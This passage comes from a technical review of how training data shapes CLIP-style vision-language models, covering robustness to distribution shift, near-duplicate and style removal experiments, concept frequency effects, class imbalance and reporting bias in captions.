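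Results from Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show roughly how large these differences are. They trained CLIP models on 15 million pairs from YFCC or LAION, and classifiers on ImageNet. The table shows how much each group of CLIP models exceeded the ImageNet models in average effective robustness, with ImageNet as the standard test set.

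| Shifted test set | Lead of YFCC models | Lead of LAION models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| ObjectNet | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| ImageNet-R | 6.2 points | 18.9 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.2 points | 16.3 points |

LAION's advantage over YFCC is large on the two test sets of drawings and other renditions, but small or absent on the two sets of photos. The averages cover models of widely varying accuracy, and each column has its own baseline, so only large differences between columns mean much.

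### Why mixing sources dilutes robustness

A model trained on several sources can be less robust than one trained on the best of them. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting line lay between those of the two sources, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as they changed the proportions. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the mixture of 15 million. A model trained on all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on every shifted test set than a model trained on the best single source for that set.

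The dilution lowers effective robustness, but adding a weaker source can still raise accuracy on shifted images because the model has more data to learn from. In that case, accuracy on ImageNet rises by more than the better source's line would predict. The effect does not depend on captions, since Nguyen and colleagues found it in ordinary classifiers trained on mixtures of two small labelled datasets, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

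They explain it with a model of two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which an image is a vector

$$x = y\,\theta + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\rho}\,z$$

Here θ is a direction that shows how the features of an image indicate its class in a particular source, z is random noise, and a larger ρ means less noise. In the simplest version, training averages y·x over all the images, which recovers θ plus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Each test set k has its own direction θ_k and its own noise level ρ_k. The accuracy on it then satisfies

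$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_k) \approx q\,\rho_k\cos(\theta_k, \theta)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The factor q depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training algorithm, but is the same for every test set. If test set 1 is the standard one and test set 2 the shifted one, q cancels from the ratio of their transformed accuracies, which is the slope of the line:

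$$\text{slope} = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

More data therefore moves a model along its line without changing the slope. Mixing sources changes the slope because the mixture's direction is the weighted average of the sources' directions. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the slope for a mixture of two sources always lies between the slopes for each source.

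Suppose that images have two features, shape and texture, and that the noise level is the same in photos and sketches. Both features indicate the class equally well in photos, so the photo test has the direction (1, 1). Only shape helps with sketches, so the sketch test has the direction (1, 0). A source that contains only photos has the direction (1, 1) and a slope of 0.71. A source with many drawings might have the direction (1, 0.5) and a slope of 0.94, in which case an equal mixture of the two sources would have the direction (1, 0.75) and a slope of 0.81. For models that score 84% on photos, accuracy on sketches would be 76% with the photo source, 83% with the drawings and 79% with the mixture.

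The dilution occurs because a linear classifier has a single set of weights for all images, so adding photos makes it rely more on texture even when it classifies a sketch. A deep network could in principle use texture for photos and shape for sketches, so the theorem doesn't show that dilution must occur in CLIP. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments, which used at most 30 million pairs.

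Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gave results on the same line as a single model trained on both sources. Averaging takes little compute, so it is a practical way to predict the robustness of a mixture before training on it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. They also use the same linear model to explain why filtering pairs by image-text similarity may help. But the best source depends on the kind of shift. If the shifts aren't known in advance, a mixture is a reasonable compromise, since its line is never the lowest.

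These results concern zero-shot models. In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of pretraining source matters most when there are few examples for fine-tuning, and less as the number of examples grows. This is consistent with the wildlife experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues, in which models pretrained on different sources were about equally robust after fine-tuning.

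### Removing close matches to the test images

Models trained on LAION may do well on sketches simply because LAION contains the test images or close copies of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They compared images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near duplicate among LAION's 400 million pairs, while 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set.

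Accuracy was higher on test images with close matches in the training data. A LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate, but 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38. This correlation doesn't prove that the matches raised accuracy, because a sketch with many similar images on the web may also be more typical and therefore easier to classify.

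The team therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test image, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. After this step, LAION was no closer to the test set than ImageNet. They started from 200 million LAION pairs without duplicates and added the ImageNet training images, which they captioned by inserting the class names into a template.

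For ImageNet-Sketch, the procedure removed 8.3 million pairs, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet each had fewer than 300,000 close matches, and removing them hardly affected accuracy.

The model trained without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet model with that score would reach roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the model still led by about 30 points. Close matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

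Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered deleting all sketches but saw no clear way to define them. For instance, they were unsure whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photo should count.

### Removing a whole visual style

A year later, an overlapping team (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found a workable definition in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorting images mainly by texture. Natural images are photos or realistic computer graphics that preserve fine texture. Renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, simplify or flatten it. The team labelled collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases as ambiguous. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers, and set strict thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted for each style belonged to it.

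The classifiers selected 57 million pairs with natural images and 16 million with renditions from the 200 million LAION pairs. The researchers left out the rest, which included many ordinary photos that the classifiers had labeled with too little confidence. They also cleaned the test sets, because several supposed rendition sets contained photos. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pairs each.

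| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample, though slightly more accurate on natural images. The gap remained at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million pairs, with models trained only on natural images reaching about 40% of the accuracy of ordinary LAION models on most rendition tests.

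The two studies reached different conclusions because they removed different images. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the 2023 procedure removed near copies of that sketch but left sketches of cats and dog sketches that looked sufficiently different. The 2024 team ran its classifiers on the earlier study's training set, pruned of close matches to all six test sets, and found that at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% in the unpruned data. The model could still learn from more than 11 million renditions. So CLIP needs training images in the same general style as the test images, but not near copies of them.

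Captions probably contribute to this, since they can teach a model to ignore the difference between photos and drawings only if the model is trained on both. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because removing the renditions also removed their captions.

Natural images help somewhat, since training sets that contained more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. For a fixed total number of images, balanced mixtures gave the best average over both kinds of test. The paper is inconsistent about whether the better mixtures lean towards natural images or renditions, but both of the ranges it gives include equal shares.

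Image style can't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photos, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so any advantage CLIP has on those tests doesn't come from having seen drawings.

### Two standard test sets instead of one

When ImageNet is the standard test set, effective robustness compares ImageNet classifiers, which were trained on that distribution, with CLIP models, which usually were not. To test how much this matters, Shi and colleagues built another standard test set from YFCC photos, with labels matched from the captions.

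YFCC models were generally more robust on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ranking reversed when the YFCC test set was the standard. Each group did relatively poorly on the standard set that didn't match its training data, so the baseline predicted a low score on the shifted images, and the models exceeded it.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two standard test sets at once, one for each source of training data:

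$$\text{logit}(\beta) = w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_2) + b$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the two standard sets, β is the predicted accuracy on the shifted set, and logit is the transformation used earlier, log(p/(1 − p)). They fit the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b to the models from both sources, along with models trained on mixtures. Effective robustness is again the difference between actual and predicted accuracy, but the baseline is now a plane instead of a line.

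The plane fits much better when the models differ in training data. For ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points with one standard set to 1.3 points with two. The average effective robustness of LAION models across four shifts fell from 6.0 points to zero, and that of YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8. The method also worked fairly well on existing LAION models that were not used in the fit. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

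Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real gain in effective robustness, but the models may still be better at recognising sketches. The new measure controls for the score on a test set drawn from LAION. That test set probably contains renditions, since LAION does, so a model that has learned to recognise them will score higher on it. Controlling for the score therefore removes part of the benefit of varied training images. The original measure is more useful for choosing a model to apply to sketches, and the new one for testing whether a training method adds anything beyond its data. The new measure requires knowing the training data, which OpenAI has not released for the original CLIP.

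### New combinations of class and style

The 2023 study left open whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photos of dogs and sketches of other animals. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* addressed this with controlled mixtures of styles and classes. The main experiments combined ImageNet-Captions with DomainNet, a labelled dataset of photos, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough line drawings ("quickdraw"). DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers wrote them from templates.

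The researchers trained every model on photos of all the classes, varied the other training images, and tested each model on sketches of the same classes. In the table, "rival classes" are other classes that the model could choose in the test, and "unrelated classes" are ones it couldn't.

| Images in training besides photos | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of rival classes | 19.2% |
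| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of rival classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches of rival and test classes | 44.3% |

The four other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points even though the model never saw a sketch from DomainNet. Adding sketches of rival classes lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers suggest that the model learns a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat or a horse, the model treats the sketch style as evidence for those two classes and mislabels a sketch of a dog. Sketches of unrelated classes teach the model about the style without linking it to any of the rival classes. However, these sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch, so a different range of objects may account for some of the gain.

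Even the best mixture without sketches of the test classes fell 7 points short of the model trained on them. This supports a middle position between the two removal studies, that CLIP can combine a class and a style it has learned separately, but direct examples of the combination still help.

Accuracy depended on which styles were included as well as how many. When the researchers added styles one at a time, some improved accuracy considerably and others slightly reduced it. Classifiers trained on class labels also benefited from more styles, but CLIP remained more accurate. The researchers suggest this was because of richer captions, though CLIP and the classifiers were also trained with different losses.

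Quickdraw was the exception. When the training data included all the other styles, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of the quickdraw images from classes that had quickdraw examples in that data, but only 1.7% of those from other classes. The captions seemed a possible cause, because naming the style can train the encoder to separate quickdraw images from the rest. Half of the captions named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", and half used neutral wording, such as "an image of a dog".

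The researchers retrained the model with only neutral captions. The final embeddings of quickdraw images in the training data moved closer to those of other styles, which is consistent with the theory of omitted attributes. But accuracy on quickdraw images of unseen classes stayed near zero, at 0.7%. Earlier layers of the network still processed quickdraw images largely separately, with fewer neurons in common with the other styles.

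## How often each concept is named

Zero-shot classification depends on the model having learned what each named class looks like, and captions name some things far more often than others. Concept frequency is the number of training pairs that contain a given concept. CLIP models are usually less accurate on low-frequency concepts, but researchers disagree about how closely accuracy follows frequency.

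### Counting concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in five training datasets. The concepts came from 27 test datasets and were class names such as "tench", actions such as "brushing teeth", or nouns from test captions and prompts. To search the training captions, a program reduced each word to its dictionary form and listed the captions containing it. For names of several words, it counted captions containing all the words, so "a snake we saw last night" would count towards the species "night snake".

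For the images, they used RAM++, a model that estimates the probability that each concept appears in an image. They counted a concept as present only if its probability was at least 0.7, which keeps false matches rare but misses some true ones. Their main results use the matched frequency, the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept.

Searching captions for a concept's name undercounts concepts that have synonyms and overcounts those with ambiguous names. A search for "sneaker" misses "running shoes", while a search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, handled both problems with language models. ChatGPT listed the common names for each concept, a program collected the captions that contained any of them, and Llama 2 was used to filter out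 captions that didn't refer to the concept as defined. The team adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the retained captions in a small checked sample were correct. This method uses only the text, so it still counts a caption that mentions a tiger when the picture doesn't show one.

Such mismatches are common in some datasets. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if its caption and image shared none of the 4,029 concepts, and checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand.

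| Dataset | Misaligned pairs, automatic count | Misaligned pairs, hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| Conceptual Captions, 12 million | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC, 15 million | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION, 400 million | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The automatic test is lenient because an image and its caption need to share only one concept to pass. A photo of a horse under a blue sky passes if its caption mentions only the sky, and the horse goes uncounted.

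Different counting methods mostly agree on which concepts are rare. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues matched words in captions against a list of synonyms, with some exclusions. For example, they ignored captions containing "bird" when counting mechanical cranes. Their counts correlated strongly with those of Parashar and colleagues on every set of concepts except textures, whose names are more ambiguous.

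### Why web captions are long-tailed

A distribution is long-tailed if a few items are very common and many are rare. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in all four datasets in the table. Pairwise correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although the datasets differ widely in size and in how their creators cleaned them. The frequencies are probably similar because all four datasets come from the web, where people post many more pictures of dogs than of wormsnakes.

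Collecting data with a list of search terms doesn't remove the tail of rare concepts. Parashar and colleagues examined MetaCLIP, a dataset built from 500,000 search phrases with at most 20,000 images for each. The phrases had about 1,200 images on average, but over half had fewer than 50, including "poke bonnet", a type of hat. The cap reduces the number of images for common phrases but doesn't add any for rare ones.

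### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues compared the frequency of each concept with the accuracy of ten CLIP models on it. The models had ResNet or vision transformer image encoders, and each had trained on one of the four datasets above. Across 17 classification datasets, average accuracy followed a log-linear relation,

$$\text{acc}(c) \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f(c)$$

where f(c) is the frequency of concept c, and a and b are constants for a given model. The constant b is the number of points that go with a tenfold increase in frequency.

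Suppose, for example, that b is 10 and accuracy is 30% for concepts with 100 examples. Accuracy would then be 40% for concepts with 1,000 examples, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000. The first 10-point gain takes 900 more examples, the second takes 9,000 and the third takes 90,000. The paper's title refers to this exponential growth. The line must eventually flatten, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

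The accuracies that the team reported for one architecture, ViT-B/16, show the actual slopes.

| Training data | No examples found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| Conceptual Captions, 12 million | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC, 15 million | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
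| LAION, 400 million | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

From the second column to the last, accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in how often a concept is named, by about 9 or 10 points for Conceptual Captions, 7 for YFCC and 6 for LAION.

The LAION model scored about 52% on concepts with no examples found, as high as on those with one to ten. Its training data probably included many of these concepts under other names, or in images that the tagger missed. The total amount of data also matters. On concepts with 100 to 1,000 examples, accuracy was 27.5% for the model trained on the smallest dataset and 61.3% for the LAION model. Unless the count misses far more examples in LAION, a model must learn much of what it needs to recognize a concept from examples of other things.

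The slopes also compare different concepts, rather than the same concept before and after adding examples. Many rare concepts are bird species or aircraft variants, which would be hard to tell apart at any frequency. Collecting ten times as many pictures of a particular warbler could therefore improve accuracy less than the slope implies. Accuracy dipped for some very common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of these have ambiguous names, such as "watch" and "bear", or are so broad that their images have little in common.

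### Controls for similarity and for the source of the data

A frequent concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to test images from a set of 200 million LAION pairs and examined a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. According to an appendix, the removed pairs were those closest to the ImageNet validation set, so close matches to the other test datasets may have stayed in.

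The relation also appeared in a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images and captions with a different mix of concepts. It held for different prompts and for two variants of CLIP's training objective, and a similar trend appeared in 24 image generators.

Counting concepts only in the captions or only in the images gave the same kind of line. These results therefore can't show whether accuracy depends on how often a concept appears in images or how often captions name it. Parashar and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of names by replacing class names in the prompts with their most common synonyms in LAION. For example, they changed "cash machine" to "ATM", which is ten times as frequent. These replacements raised zero-shot accuracy with the same model and test images. Low accuracy on some classes is therefore partly due to an uncommon name rather than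 an unfamiliar object.

They also retrieved up to 500 LAION images per class by searching captions for any of the class's names, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen CLIP embeddings. Combining this classifier with the improved prompts raised accuracy further. Since the image encoder didn't change, its embeddings must already have contained information about rare classes that the text prompts alone didn't use.

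Some classes also remain difficult because they have no common name. CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake. The chatbot GPT-4V and the image generator DALL-E 3 also got the night snake wrong at the time.

### Frequency effects and imbalance effects

A model can fail on a rare class because it has seen too few examples to learn what the class looks like, which is a frequency effect. It can also fail because other classes are much more common, which is an imbalance effect.

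Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos of house cats and 10 of lynxes. In 50 of the house cat photos and 8 of the lynx photos, the animal has pointed ears and a blurred body. A classifier that learns these proportions will label every such photo "house cat", because that is correct for 50 of the 58. But on a test set with equal numbers of both animals, "lynx" would be correct for 94% of such photos, since this appearance is 16 times as common among lynxes. The classifier mislabels these lynxes because they were rare in training, even though it has learned what lynxes look like.

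Collecting ten times as many photos in the same proportions would reduce the frequency effect but not the imbalance, which rebalancing can correct without new photos.

Wen and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They calculated the rank correlation of a class's training frequency with the model's accuracy on it, and with the number of test images the model assigned to it. The second correlation tests for imbalance more directly, because a model biased towards common classes will predict them too often. Both correlations were weaker for CLIP than for classifiers trained on labels, and the number of images CLIP assigned to a class was almost unrelated to the class's frequency.

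### Why CLIP depends less on class frequency

To find the cause of CLIP's advantage, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP models and classifiers on ImageNet-Captions with the same kind of image encoder and closely matched settings. Descriptive text explained only part of the advantage. Much of the rest came from differences in the comparisons used by the two training losses.

A classifier compares each training image with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the same batch. With 1,024 images per batch, these captions covered about 600 ImageNet classes. The team restricted the classifier in the same way by having it choose among a changing subset of classes, which always included the correct ones for the batch. This reduced the classifier's bias to about the level of CLIP with template captions. Smaller subsets reduced the bias more, and subsets of about 100 classes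 also improved accuracy.

Wen and colleagues suggest that leaving out most of the common classes lets a model concentrate on a rare class when one of its images appears. A rough count shows how large this implicit rebalancing can be. Suppose one class has 100,000 of a million training images and another has 10. In one pass through the data, a classifier pulls the rare class towards its own images 10 times and pushes it away from other images 999,990 times, or about 100,000 pushes for each pull. The common class gets 9 pushes for each pull.

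If the images come in batches of 1,000 and only the classes present in a batch compete, the rare class appears in about 10 batches. It still gets 10 pulls, but only 9,990 pushes, or about 1,000 for each pull. The common class appears in every batch, so its ratio stays at 9 to 1. The restriction therefore shrinks the gap between the two classes' ratios about a hundredfold without changing the data. In practice the pushes differ in strength, so the real effect on the embedding will differ from what these counts imply.

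The team varied the images as well, using LAION pairs whose captions matched ImageNet classes:

- **Imbalance.** With the number of images fixed at about 450,000, models were more biased when class frequencies followed LAION's extreme distribution than when they followed that of ImageNet-Captions. Web data therefore don't protect a model from imbalance by themselves.
- **Variety within classes.** A looser filter on the captions let in more varied images of each class, and models trained on these were less biased.
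- **Scale.** As the dataset grew from about 100,000 to 3.26 million images, accuracy rose and the influence of class frequency fell. A frozen text encoder from the original CLIP improved both further, but the benefit disappeared if training continued to change that encoder.
- **Other concepts.** On YFCC, adding pairs that named none of the ImageNet classes made CLIP more accurate and less biased on those classes. A classifier restricted to ImageNet labels can't use such pairs.

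In a more extreme test, the team cut some classes in ImageNet-Captions to a single image or to none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on them, so comparing only the classes in a batch can't make up for missing examples. CLIP with the frozen text encoder did much better, because that encoder had already learned the class names from 400 million other pairs. A classifier approached this result only when it used both class embeddings from CLIP's text encoder and changing subsets of classes.

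### How both findings can hold

Udandarao and colleagues report a strong relation between frequency and accuracy, while Wen and colleagues report a weak one. Much of the difference arises because Udandarao's group plots the average accuracy of all concepts with a similar frequency, whereas Wen's group correlates frequency with the accuracies of individual classes.

Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in frequency, but classes of equal frequency differ in difficulty, which gives their accuracies a standard deviation of 25 points. If log₁₀ frequency has a standard deviation of 0.8, it contributes a standard deviation of 8 points to accuracy, and the correlation across individual classes is 8/√(8² + 25²), or about 0.3. Averaging over groups of 100 classes with similar frequencies reduces the standard deviation due to difficulty to 2.5 points and raises the correlation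 to about 0.95, but leaves the slope unchanged.

When Wen and colleagues grouped classes by frequency, average accuracy was lower for the rare groups, but accuracy varied widely within each group. They found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten mentions in YFCC, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. Its average over the 29 classes was 48%, higher than the 32% to 38% that the YFCC models in the study by Udandarao and colleagues reached on all of ImageNet. Some of the 29 classes may be easy to recognise, and the count probably missed some of their examples.

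The choice of concepts matters too. Wen and colleagues found stronger correlations on bird species, flowers and satellite images than on ImageNet, and the other study's wider set of concepts includes many such categories. Wen and colleagues' main claim, that CLIP is less biased than a classifier, is also comparative, so it can be true even if CLIP needs exponentially more examples for each further gain.

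### Combinations of familiar concepts

Frequency would limit models more if they had to see every combination of objects as well as every object. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*) tested models on photos and captions whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all in the same image-caption pair. The models had to find the photo that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photo.

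When searching for photos, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. They did slightly worse when searching for captions. Success on a new combination depended on the geometric mean of the frequencies of its objects,

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where f(oᵢ) is the frequency of object i and n is the number of objects. If one object has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the mean is 1,000. Adding 900 examples of the rare object raises it as much as adding 90,000 examples of the common one, so the rarest object tends to limit performance. The relation was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale, but flattened for the best models as they approached perfect scores. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination of three or more objects as new even if the model had seen some of them together, and they tested only objects, not actions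 or attributes.

Familiar objects are nevertheless harder to recognise in unusual company. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often two words appear in the same LAION caption, relative to what their separate frequencies would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2) = \log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero if they are independent, and negative if they appear together less often than chance. Researchers generated images of 200,000 pairs, each with one ImageNet object and one other object. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest.

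Generated images of strange pairs might be harder to recognise, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photos, and still found a gap of 10 points. Wiedemer and colleagues' retrieval tests may hide this effect, because they counted a search as successful if the right answer was among the first ten results, and because they took their combinations from real photos, which seldom contain the strangest pairs.

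### Scale and newer models

Larger models narrow the gap on rare concepts, though by different amounts in different tests. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the rarest concepts in their study and ran 40 CLIP models on it. A small model trained on LAION scored 60.2% on ImageNet and 32.9% on the rare concepts, a gap of 27 points. The largest model, trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, scored 80.1% and 63.5%, a gap of 17 points. Some of the gap arises because the rare concepts include birds that look like other birds and aircraft that look like other aircraft. In Qu and Xie's experiments, a much larger model reduced the accuracy gap between common and uncommon pairs only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

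In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of more data by training SigLIP models, which are similar to CLIP, on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so each increase in size gave the model about ten times as many different examples of every concept, in the same proportions. Each model saw 100 billion examples in total, with repeats where necessary.

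| Test | Error with 1 billion pairs | Error with 10 billion | Error with 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Landmarks from around the world, zero-shot | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Household photos, identifying where they were taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

The last tenfold increase in dataset size lowered the ImageNet error by only 0.7 points, but it lowered the error in identifying where household photos were taken by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to rare, culturally specific concepts that a smaller dataset barely covers. However, they didn't count those concepts, and the location test used ten labelled examples per place instead of text prompts, so it doesn't show that the model had learned more names. The small gain on ImageNet doesn't contradict the log-linear relation, because each concept appeared about as often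 during training and only the variety of examples grew.

Changing how often a model sees rare concepts affects its accuracy. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) again found a log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy in models trained on LAION. Showing rare concepts more often improved accuracy on them, even with half as many training samples as the standard model, and barely reduced accuracy on common ones. This result is stronger evidence that frequency itself matters than a comparison between different concepts would be.

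Recent models still have trouble with some concepts, but the cause is harder to establish because developers often don't release the training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used the frequency of emotion words in Google Books as an indirect measure of how often they appeared in the training data. This frequency correlated with how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised each emotion. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concept phrases and found that later models were not necessarily better at recognising them. Gains in overall accuracy also didn't extend consistently to all seven concept categories in the test.

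## What captions leave out and what they wrongly associate

The number of captions that name a concept depends on how often the concept appears in images and how often people mention it when it does. Few people would caption a kitchen photo "a kettle to the left of a toaster, seen from eye level". People tend to leave out details that seem obvious or irrelevant, which researchers call reporting bias. It is one source of the selection bias that Cai and colleagues describe, and it affects some kinds of detail far more than others.

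### Why people omit details

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain reporting bias through pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxims of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have grounds for, and try to be relevant and clear.

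Most people would caption a picture "a cat and a dog" even if "a cat left of a dog" were also accurate. The longer caption makes the arrangement seem important, and it leaves open whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. Counting six cats takes effort, and readers seldom need more than "a group of cats". People rarely write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog. If a photo shows a boy throwing a ball, it is too obvious to mention that the ball will soon fall.

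People also leave out typical colours. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is more likely than "yellow banana", since readers already expect bananas to be yellow. They set this case aside because colours look similar across objects, so a model can learn "yellow" from captions about cars and raincoats and apply it to bananas. Other omitted details don't transfer so easily. The moments before a football match and before an exam look nothing alike, so a model can't learn the appearance of "before" from one and recognise it in the other.

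### How often captions mention each kind of detail

To estimate how rare these details are, Kamath and colleagues searched several datasets for keywords about positions, counts, negation and time. They then checked 100 matching examples of each kind in each dataset by hand, because a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". Count keywords appeared in 8.8% of LAION captions, but only about a fifth of those they checked gave the number of something visible.

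The table shows the corrected estimates. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are models that give text answers to questions about images, and their training data include descriptions, questions and answers.

| Dataset | Positions | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 2 billion | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
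| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. GPT-4 wrote much of the text in the LLaVA data, and many of its statements about counts and positions were wrong. These errors are perturbation bias rather than omission.

These datasets contain different images, so the writers' habits may not be the only reason their captions differ. Kamath and colleagues therefore asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photos under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 of the captions described positions, 23 gave counts, 2 used negation and 2 referred to time. When the instructions asked for all four, the numbers rose to 14, 39, 52 and 44. The instructions for Molmo's captions, which ask for counts and positions, produced 21 and 43 captions with those, but only 12 with negation and 1 about time. This suggests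 that people can describe these things but seldom do unless asked.

Cai and colleagues counted a wider range of concepts in the 400 million captions of the smaller LAION dataset. They searched for the names and synonyms of 146 concepts in 15 groups, including animals, colours, emotions, the viewpoint of the photo and post-processing effects. On average, a colour appeared in 2.16% of captions, an object in 1.63% and a post-processing effect in 0.0118%. That is about 8.6 million captions for each colour and 47,000 for each effect.

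These percentages don't show how often people omit a visible attribute, because that also depends on how many of the images have it. If 0.02% of the images were sepia, a rate of 0.0118% would mean that more than half of their captions mentioned it, but if 1% were sepia, only about one in 85 would.

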